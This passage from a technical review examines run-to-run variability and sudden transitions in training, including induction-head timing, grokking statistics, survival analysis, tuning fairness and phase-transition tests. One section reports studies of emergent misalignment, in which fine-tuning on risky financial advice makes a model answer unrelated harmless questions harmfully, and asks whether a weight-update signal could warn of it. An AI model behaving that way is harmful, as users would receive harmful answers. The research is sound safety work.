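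The timing of broader changes was more regular. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide training into states. The 160-million-parameter models changed state at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 1,600 steps for each change. In the largest models, however, the standard deviation was over 20,000 steps for the first three changes, even excluding the two outlying runs.

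Some of the regularity may come from the shared training schedule. The models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and then more slowly as the rate declined. Runs with different seeds all used the same schedule, so a change that depends on the learning rate would happen at a similar step in each run.

The best evidence for predictable timing comes from induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B and the context length C, the number of tokens the model can see at once. They identified the step at which the heads' attention to the right token began to rise, and found that

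steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Pythia's batches have 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, but each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the heads appear after 55% more text.

The formula has no term for model size because size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens. That figure overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so both the predicted and observed values depend on B and C. In a fairer test, they predicted the timing in models left out of the fit, and R² was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9.

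Induction heads never formed when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when pairs of tokens were repeated too rarely in the same context. Larger batches produced the heads in fewer steps, but with the total amount of text fixed, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64.

These results show that an abrupt change can be predictable. Induction heads may be easier to predict than other abrupt gains, because phrases often repeat in ordinary text and almost every batch trains the model to copy. Training may provide much less practice in the skills that Baherwani and colleagues found in only some seeds. With three seeds per configuration, the experiments could also easily have missed an occasional slow run.

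### An internal transition that did not replicate

Some reported sudden changes are in a model's behaviour rather than its skills. In emergent misalignment, a developer trains a model further on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, and it begins to give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this change coincides with a sharp turn in the direction of the weight updates. If this link were reliable, developers could watch for the turn as a warning.

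Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights. They froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training had three stages that alternated between bad and good financial advice, starting with bad advice in some runs and good advice in others. To measure the model's behaviour, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model grade the answers.

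The bad advice made the model misaligned, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent internal transition. They compared each short stretch of the adapter's path with the one before it, using a score that is −1 if the weights keep moving in the same direction and +1 if they reverse completely. The score spiked around step 200 of the first stage, as if the path had turned sharply, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in harmful answers. In later stages, the score had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse.

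The comparison with behaviour is imperfect because the spike comes from a run with the smallest possible adapter, while the harmful-answer rates come from a run with a larger one. Rao and colleagues also don't report how the results vary between seeds, so the turn might appear in some runs and not in others. The study weakens the case for a general warning sign but doesn't rule out a transition in Turner and colleagues' original set-up.

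A second apparent jump, in which a model seemed to realign suddenly and permanently, came mostly from a difference in answer length between the training datasets. When Rao and colleagues switched from bad advice to good, the rate of harmful answers dropped after only 40 examples, and another round of bad advice did not raise it again. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice made the model misaligned again.

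### Which studies retuned the learning rate

The experiments on grokking showed that changing the learning rate can make a model generalise earlier or prevent it from generalising. How much the seed appears to affect a language model could likewise depend on whether the learning rate suits that model. The table shows how each study set the learning rate.

| | Models | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
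| Wei and colleagues | Published models from several developers | As each developer had chosen |
| Zhao and colleagues | Small transformers and Qwen2.5 | One value per task, the same at every size |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Public Pythia models | As in the public models |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia models with new seeds | As in the original Pythia models |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Their own models at three sizes, and public Pythia models | 0.0005 for all their own models |
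| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | One value for each type of adapter |

None of these studies searched for the best learning rate at each size and then compared seeds. One exception among studies of emergent misalignment is *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, in which Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, though not to study seeds or sudden changes. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using two learning rates and five schedules for changing the rate during training, to see whether any run could fit the bad advice equally well and stay better aligned on other questions.

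With only 24 test questions, some runs seemed to manage this, by up to 19 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest advantage was about 4 points. The schedules affected how well the model fitted the bad advice, which mostly determined how misaligned it became. On this task, tuning the learning rate doesn't seem to be an easy way to fit the advice without misalignment, but the result is little evidence of whether a sudden gain in ability would survive tuning.

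Zhao and colleagues' central point doesn't depend on tuning. With their settings, the same training recipe sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a researcher who did only one run per size could have mistaken chance for a threshold. Baherwani and colleagues' attention test also remains valid, because it compares two checkpoints from the same run.

The effect of model size is much less certain. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, but Zhao and colleagues used 0.001 for all their counting networks, from 1 head per layer to 16. The success rate's dip at intermediate widths could come from a learning rate that suited those networks badly. A poorly suited learning rate could also explain some of the gradual rise in the success rate on addition, and better settings might let smaller networks succeed more often. The minimum capacity they identified is therefore the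 smallest size that worked with the training settings they used.

It is also unknown whether tuning would merge the two clusters, and results from smaller networks are mixed. Hu and colleagues' stabilised recipe stopped seeds from taking different training paths on modular addition, but Manir and Rupa's best weight decays left the relative spread between seeds as large as before or larger. The evidence for stability is also limited by the settings tested. Aoyama and colleagues' formula has no term for the learning rate, which they kept at 0.0005 as they changed the batch size. The exponent for batch size might differ under the common practice of raising both together.

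The usual way of tuning might not help at all on the question-formation task. Developers normally choose the settings with the lowest loss on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Both grammatical rules give the same answers on those examples, so a network that has learned the wrong rule would look as well tuned as one that has learned the right rule.

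## How to test whether a transition is robust

Experimenters who retune a network and compare seeds can easily mistake chance for a real effect. Yoshiyuki Ootani's *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* describes three striking effects that appeared in early runs but disappeared under closer testing.

### Three effects that vanished

Ootani further trained a published language model with only 11,856 weights on arithmetic. The main task, addition modulo 10, has 100 possible questions. Each run used 80 for training and the other 20 for testing. A run counted as grokked if its test accuracy ever reached 70%. Every run started from the same published weights, so the seed changed only the split of the questions and the order of the batches.

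The grok rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. The paper gives ten seeds for each value, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27%. That figure probably comes from a larger experiment at the same weight decay, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked. At 0.1, ten runs generalised after about 320 to 760 epochs, very soon after fitting the training data. The study is therefore informative about whether this network generalises, but much less so about the delay between fitting and generalising.

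The first effect looked like a limit on what the model could learn, because none of ten runs generalised on the task (a × b + c × d) modulo 10 when trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible questions. In the second, changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut success from 95% to 55%. In the third, using a graphics processor seemed to cut it to 45%. Ootani calls these percentages grok rates from single seeds, but a single run either groks or doesn't, so they are probably test accuracies.

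The apparent limit was based on ten seeds, but it disappeared when the settings changed. Some runs succeeded at a higher weight decay, and all ten succeeded when trained on 30% of the questions. More seeds at the original settings would not have shown that the limit depended on those settings.

The other two effects disappeared with more seeds. The thread count can affect a run because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. At a weight decay of 0.01, going from one thread to four changed the outcome of 49 of 300 runs. With one seed, the best test accuracy fell from 80% to 0%, and with another it rose from 25% to 100%. Yet the totals were almost the same, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. At a weight decay of 0.1, moving from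 an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes, but the totals were 86 and 85 successes.

Changing the processor altered the outcomes almost as much as new seeds would have, but the seed still had a strong influence when only the thread count changed. The thread-count change altered 16% of outcomes, at success rates of 25% and 27%, where runs with unrelated seeds would disagree about 38% of the time. The processor change altered 19%, at success rates of 86% and 85%, where runs with unrelated seeds would disagree only about 25% of the time. Ootani treats the two results as similar because similar shares of outcomes changed.

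### How many runs a claim needs

If each run succeeds with probability p, two runs with the same settings have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 39% when p is 27%. A researcher who does one run before an irrelevant change and one after therefore has a 39% chance of seeing a difference that the change didn't cause.

Repeated failures also don't rule out a fairly high success rate. Zero successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate as high as about 26%, by the usual one-sided 95% standard, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 5%. Fewer runs rule out even less. In one of Ootani's pilots, on a task similar to the one with the apparent limit, none of three runs grokked, but three of ten later runs with the same amount of data did. If the true rate is 30%, three runs will all fail 34% of the time.

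Small samples also miss rare kinds of run. In Hu and colleagues' forty runs, 5% took the fastest route. An experiment with five seeds would miss a route that rare with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An experimenter needs 59 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Ten seeds per setting are enough to detect a large effect. Ootani's grok rates correspond to two successes in ten runs without weight decay and nine in ten with weight decay of 0.1. If weight decay made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 180 experiments. Showing that two rates are equal is much harder. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) compared models with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights, and in one condition 2, 3 and 2 out of 12 runs per size grokked. The paper correctly calls these rates statistically indistinguishable, but two successes in 12 are consistent with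 any true rate from about 5% to 45%.

### Pairing runs by seed

An experimenter can learn more from the same number of runs by using each seed in both conditions. The paired runs then share their data split, batch order and initial weights, so an easy seed helps both conditions equally. The table below comes from Ootani's comparison of thread counts.

| | Grokked on four threads | Did not grok on four threads |
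|---|---|---|
| Grokked on one thread | 53 | 21 |
| Did not grok on one thread | 28 | 198 |

McNemar's test uses only the 49 seeds whose outcome changed. If the thread count had no overall effect, each would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would occur in 39% of such experiments. The observed split is therefore no evidence of an effect. Passing the usual 5% threshold would have required a split of at least 17 to 32. The paired data put the true difference in grok rate between 7 percentage points in favour of four threads and 2 in favour of one. Without pairing, the same precision would have required more than twice as many runs.

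Pairing helps only if the change leaves the seed's choices intact, which a change in network width usually doesn't.

### Runs that never generalise

If a run has not generalised when training stops, the experimenter knows only that its grokking time is longer than the training limit. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Song and Ye discarded these runs when they averaged learning times, which makes a slow condition look faster because it removes the slowest runs.

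Averaging only the successful runs can understate the waiting time by thousands of epochs. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026), only 8 of 25 ordinary one-layer transformers passed 95% test accuracy on addition modulo 113 within 50,000 epochs. Those 8 runs took 37,350 epochs on average. Counting each failure as 50,000 gives a restricted mean of 45,952. This still underestimates the full waiting time, because any failed run that would eventually have succeeded needed more than 50,000 epochs. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out that if every run fails, the restricted mean equals the time limit.

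Survival curves avoid choosing a value for the failures. They show the share of runs that have not yet generalised at each time, and the standard estimate is the Kaplan–Meier formula:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that generalise at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still training that had not generalised just before tᵢ. Suppose that three of five runs generalise at steps 4,000, 7,000 and 12,000, a fourth stops at step 9,000 because of a power cut, and the fifth reaches the limit of 20,000 steps without generalising. The curve falls to 4/5 at step 4,000 and to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at step 7,000. The interrupted run is not counted after step 9,000, so at step 12,000 one of the two remaining runs generalises and the curve falls to 0.3. The median is the first time at which the curve is at or below one half, in this case 12,000 steps. Discarding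 the two unfinished runs would have given a median of 7,000.

The formula assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how soon it would have generalised. This holds for runs stopped by a power cut or by a limit common to all runs. It may not hold for runs that diverge because of a high learning rate, so an experimenter should report those separately. Kataria's survival model, for instance, included the 59 runs that reached the limit but not the 28 that diverged.

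Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, used Kaplan–Meier medians to test a method that pushes a transformer towards internal activity that a second network can compress. Where only one of eight runs grokked, the median was undefined, so they marked that run's time with an asterisk and calculated no speed-up from it. Even when the median is defined, it may not reflect runs that fail to grok. In their fastest condition without weight decay, the median grokking time was 11,000 steps, compared with 1,255,000 for ordinary training, a 114-fold speed-up. But two of the eight runs with the new method had not grokked after 4 million steps, while all eight ordinary runs grokked. Counting those two runs as 4 million steps each brings the restricted mean for the new method to at least 1 million steps.

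The choice of summary can reverse a ranking. Hampton and colleagues tested two settings that differed only in whether they multiplied the network's scores by 10. Nine of ten runs succeeded without the multiplier, after an average of 911 epochs, and all ten succeeded with it, after an average of 1,240. The restricted means are 5,820 epochs without the multiplier and 1,240 with it. Omitting the multiplier is therefore better for someone who can restart slow runs, and using it is better for someone who has only one attempt.

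The share of runs that grok also depends on the training limit. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), 11 of 16 runs grokked within the 40,000-epoch limit, all between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. If training had stopped at epoch 28,000, none would have grokked.

### Giving each condition a fair chance

To test whether a transition survives better training, an experimenter has to define "better" before seeing the results. That definition matters a great deal in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026), which compares AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that makes each layer's update about equally strong in all directions. The table gives the average number of steps to 95% accuracy on addition modulo 97, with four seeds per setting. A sustained time is the step after which accuracy stays at or above 95% until the end of training.

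| Learning rate | AdamW, first crossing | Muon, first crossing | AdamW, sustained | Muon, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 runs) | 5,481 | 7,633 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 6,044 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 7,769 | 6,631 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon crosses the threshold 22% sooner. The difference disappears when each optimiser uses the learning rate that gives its earliest crossing. If the criterion is instead sustained accuracy, a different learning rate is best and Muon is ahead again. An experimenter who picks the criterion after seeing the results can therefore support either conclusion. Wang registered the first-crossing measure in advance and also reported the sustained-accuracy measure.

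Each condition also needs the same tuning effort. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers for language models and found that many reported speed-ups over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. With fair tuning, the speed-up from even the best alternatives shrank to about 10% for models with 1.2 billion weights. The same problem affects research on grokking. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), the Grokfast optimiser took 372,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, while ordinary training with a well-chosen weight decay took 27,000. Grokfast wasn't tested with the better weight decay, so the comparison doesn't show which method is faster when both are well tuned.

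Giving each method the same number of trials is a reasonable way to equalise effort, though it favours methods with few settings. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), the ranking of optimisers changed with the number of configurations tried, and an optimiser with seven settings needed many more trials than the others to get close to its best result. A graph of each method's best result against the number of trials shows these differences.

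*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a practical procedure. The researchers gave every optimiser the same number of trials on each dataset, usually widened the range and searched again if the best value lay at its edge, and retrained each winner with three seeds. To save computation, they ran the trials for only 20% of the full training length, which would fail for grokking. Trials that short would have ruled out the configuration in which 11 of 16 runs grokked, because none of them had generalised before epoch 28,861 of 40,000.

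The winning configuration then needs fresh seeds, because selection favours lucky results. If ten settings all have a true grok rate of 50% and each is tried with three seeds, there is a 74% chance that at least one succeeds all three times. This probably explains why the transformer setting that Manir and Rupa chose with three seeds did so much worse with five. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) likewise defined a measure of timing on seeds 0–14, and only then trained seeds 15–29 to test it. However, it tests only successful runs, which is safe only when few or none fail. Fresh data splits matter as well. Hampton and colleagues crossed five splits with five seeds and found that their faster design kept its advantage in every split.

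Changing one factor at a time identifies what caused an improvement. Ootani found that two small models, one trained on 80 multiplications and one on 80 additions, could together compute (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, while a single model trained on 160 complete examples never could. The pair had seen most of the possible multiplications and additions, and had also learned from the intermediate answers. To separate these two advantages, Ootani trained another single model to write out the intermediate answers for the same 160 examples. None of its ten runs grokked, which suggests that seeing most of the possible multiplications and additions was the important advantage.

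Changing factors one at a time can hide their effect if they depend on each other. Hampton and colleagues studied a published design that keeps a transformer's internal vectors at length 1 and also changes several other things. They tested all 16 combinations of four changes, with ten seeds each. Without weight decay or the tenfold multiplier, fixing only the length of the internal vectors gave no successes in ten runs, and neither did fixing only the length of the output weights for each answer. Fixing both lengths gave nine successes.

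### Measuring delay, abruptness and spread

Retuning a network may make it generalise sooner without making the timing more consistent across seeds. The table, based on Hampton and colleagues' results, shows when networks trained with weight decay first passed 95% test accuracy. It covers three settings in which all ten seeds succeeded both with and without the fixed-length vectors. The percentages are the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

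| Other changes to the network | Ordinary vectors (epochs) | Fixed-length vectors (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores multiplied by 10 | 21,900 ± 7,331 (33%) | 2,760 ± 295 (11%) |
| Fixed-length output weights | 24,680 ± 9,036 (37%) | 660 ± 190 (29%) |
| Both | 9,420 ± 1,656 (18%) | 820 ± 175 (21%) |

The spread in epochs fell greatly in every row, but mostly because the transitions came sooner. Relative to the mean, the spread fell in two rows and rose slightly in the third. In two-layer networks, the complete published design cut the average from 18,368 epochs to 1,608, while the relative spread doubled from 29% to 59%. In another comparison, the spread shrank far more than the average. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports median grokking times of 8,300 steps for AdamW and 5,400 for Muon, with five seeds each. The AdamW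 runs covered a range of 7,700 steps and the Muon runs only 100. However, the two optimisers' settings were chosen by different standards. AdamW used its fastest stable setting, while Muon used its fastest setting because none was stable.

Measuring how abrupt a transition is takes two figures, the length of the rise in steps and that length as a share of the plateau's. If the plateau shrinks from 8,400 steps to 840 while the rise still takes 600, the share goes from about 7% to about 71%. The transition then looks much more gradual, although the rise takes just as long. The experimenter must also test the network often enough to measure the rise. With a test every 200 epochs, as in Hampton and colleagues' study, a rise that takes 50 epochs and one that takes 150 can look identical.

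The conclusion should also hold at different accuracy thresholds. When Ootani raised the threshold from 70% to 80%, the grok rate fell from 90% to 70% at a weight decay of 0.1, and from 27% to 17% at 0.01. The test had only 20 questions, so the higher threshold required just two more correct answers. The grok rate was still higher at a weight decay of 0.1, which is the more important check. Papers should also report a continuous measure such as test loss, because accuracy can make a gradual improvement look sudden, as it can in language models.

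A network can also lose what it has learned. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 ordinary two-layer networks and 25 with the faster published design. All 50 passed 95% accuracy at some point, but 22 of the ordinary networks and 7 of the faster ones later fell back to 95% or below. Many recovered, and at the end of training 23 ordinary networks and 20 faster ones were above 95%. Hampton and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs to be confirmed with new runs.

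A requirement that accuracy stay high until training ends is harder to meet in longer runs, because accuracy has more chances to drop again. This may explain why Wang's paper gives Muon's sustained time at a learning rate of 0.001 as 1,856 steps in one experiment and 4,744 in another, even though the average first crossing was the same in both. A fixed window avoids this problem. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) required accuracy to average more than 98% and vary little over 40 consecutive tests, which covered 1,000 training steps.

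### Phase transitions in the physical sense

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition because the accuracy curve is steep. In physics, a phase transition also becomes sharper as the system grows. A large block of ice melts at a definite temperature, while a cluster of a few dozen molecules changes gradually over a range of temperatures. As *From Approximation to Emergence* argues, anyone who claims that grokking is a phase transition should show evidence of this sharpening and identify a quantity other than accuracy that distinguishes the two phases (an order parameter).

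Grok rates alone don't show whether a transition is robust. Verma fitted an S-shaped curve to the grok rates of 210 runs and took the curve's midpoint as the weight decay boundary. But a gradual curve also has a midpoint, so finding one doesn't show that the transition is abrupt. Verma concludes that the experiments cover too few weight decays at each model size for a proper test.

Bi and colleagues ran that test on addition modulo p, treating p as the system's size and the training fraction as the temperature. Their first experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. In a second, they looked more closely at fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, with primes up to 397. They kept the network, learning rate and weight decay the same throughout.

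Their order parameter measures how far the network's internal activity is concentrated in a few directions:

m = ln(share of variance in the five strongest directions ÷ share in all the others)

The measure m is 0 when the five directions account for half of the variance and 2.2 when they account for 90%. The share of variance in these directions grows as a network replaces memorised answers with a few regular patterns.

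The results passed three checks. As p increased, the rise in m with the training fraction became steeper. The second check used a number calculated from all the seeds at one setting:

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) ÷ (3 × (average of m²)²)

If all seeds give the same nonzero m, U is 2/3. U falls when m varies across seeds, and can become negative if a few seeds have far larger values than the rest. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at nearly the same point. Bi and colleagues found crossings near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second.

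The third check used the variation in m between seeds. At a phase transition this variation should peak, and the peak should grow without limit as the system gets larger. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off. The levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first experiment and 16 times in the second, if the fits used one peak per prime.

This is much better evidence than a steep curve from a single run, and the hypothesis could have failed at each step. The last check is the weakest because the alternative curve flattens from the start, so it would fit badly even if the peaks grew quickly over this range and then levelled off at larger primes. The crossings also depend on where m is zero, which is partly a matter of definition. Using the three strongest directions instead of five led to the same conclusion, but using ten made it less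 clear.

Censoring is a more serious problem. Bi and colleagues stopped training after at most 40,000 steps and treated the last 1,000 steps as the network's final state, but some networks near the boundary may have needed longer. Grokking takes much longer as the training data shrink, and Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked with only 30% of the addition table. The boundary near 40% may therefore partly reflect the step limit. Repeating the runs with a much higher limit would show whether the boundary moves.

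The test also left open whether the transition would be first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two distinct phases coexist at the boundary, while in a continuous one the order parameter changes without a jump. In the first experiment, the minimum of U tended towards zero at large p, which suggested a continuous transition. In the second, it tended towards −0.67, which suggested a first-order one. But a first-order transition should also split the seeds near the boundary into two clusters, and Bi and colleagues found only one. Two clusters would have supported *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, which predicts first-order transitions in which networks stay trapped in the old phase until noise lets them escape.

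*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) varied the size of the network rather than the size of the task, and tracked bursts of activity in the gradients during training. It also reports a transition, but one in which the measured dimension of these bursts changes continuously. The two results can't directly confirm each other, because a boundary that sharpens as the task grows may not sharpen as the network grows.

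Bi and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, so even a confirmed phase transition in their sense would not explain the sudden rise in accuracy within a run. It also would not show that the boundary holds under better training. In a separate set of runs modulo 113, the boundary shifted when they changed the weight decay. To test whether the sharpening depends on one choice of settings, researchers could tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each prime, then repeat the three checks with fresh seeds.
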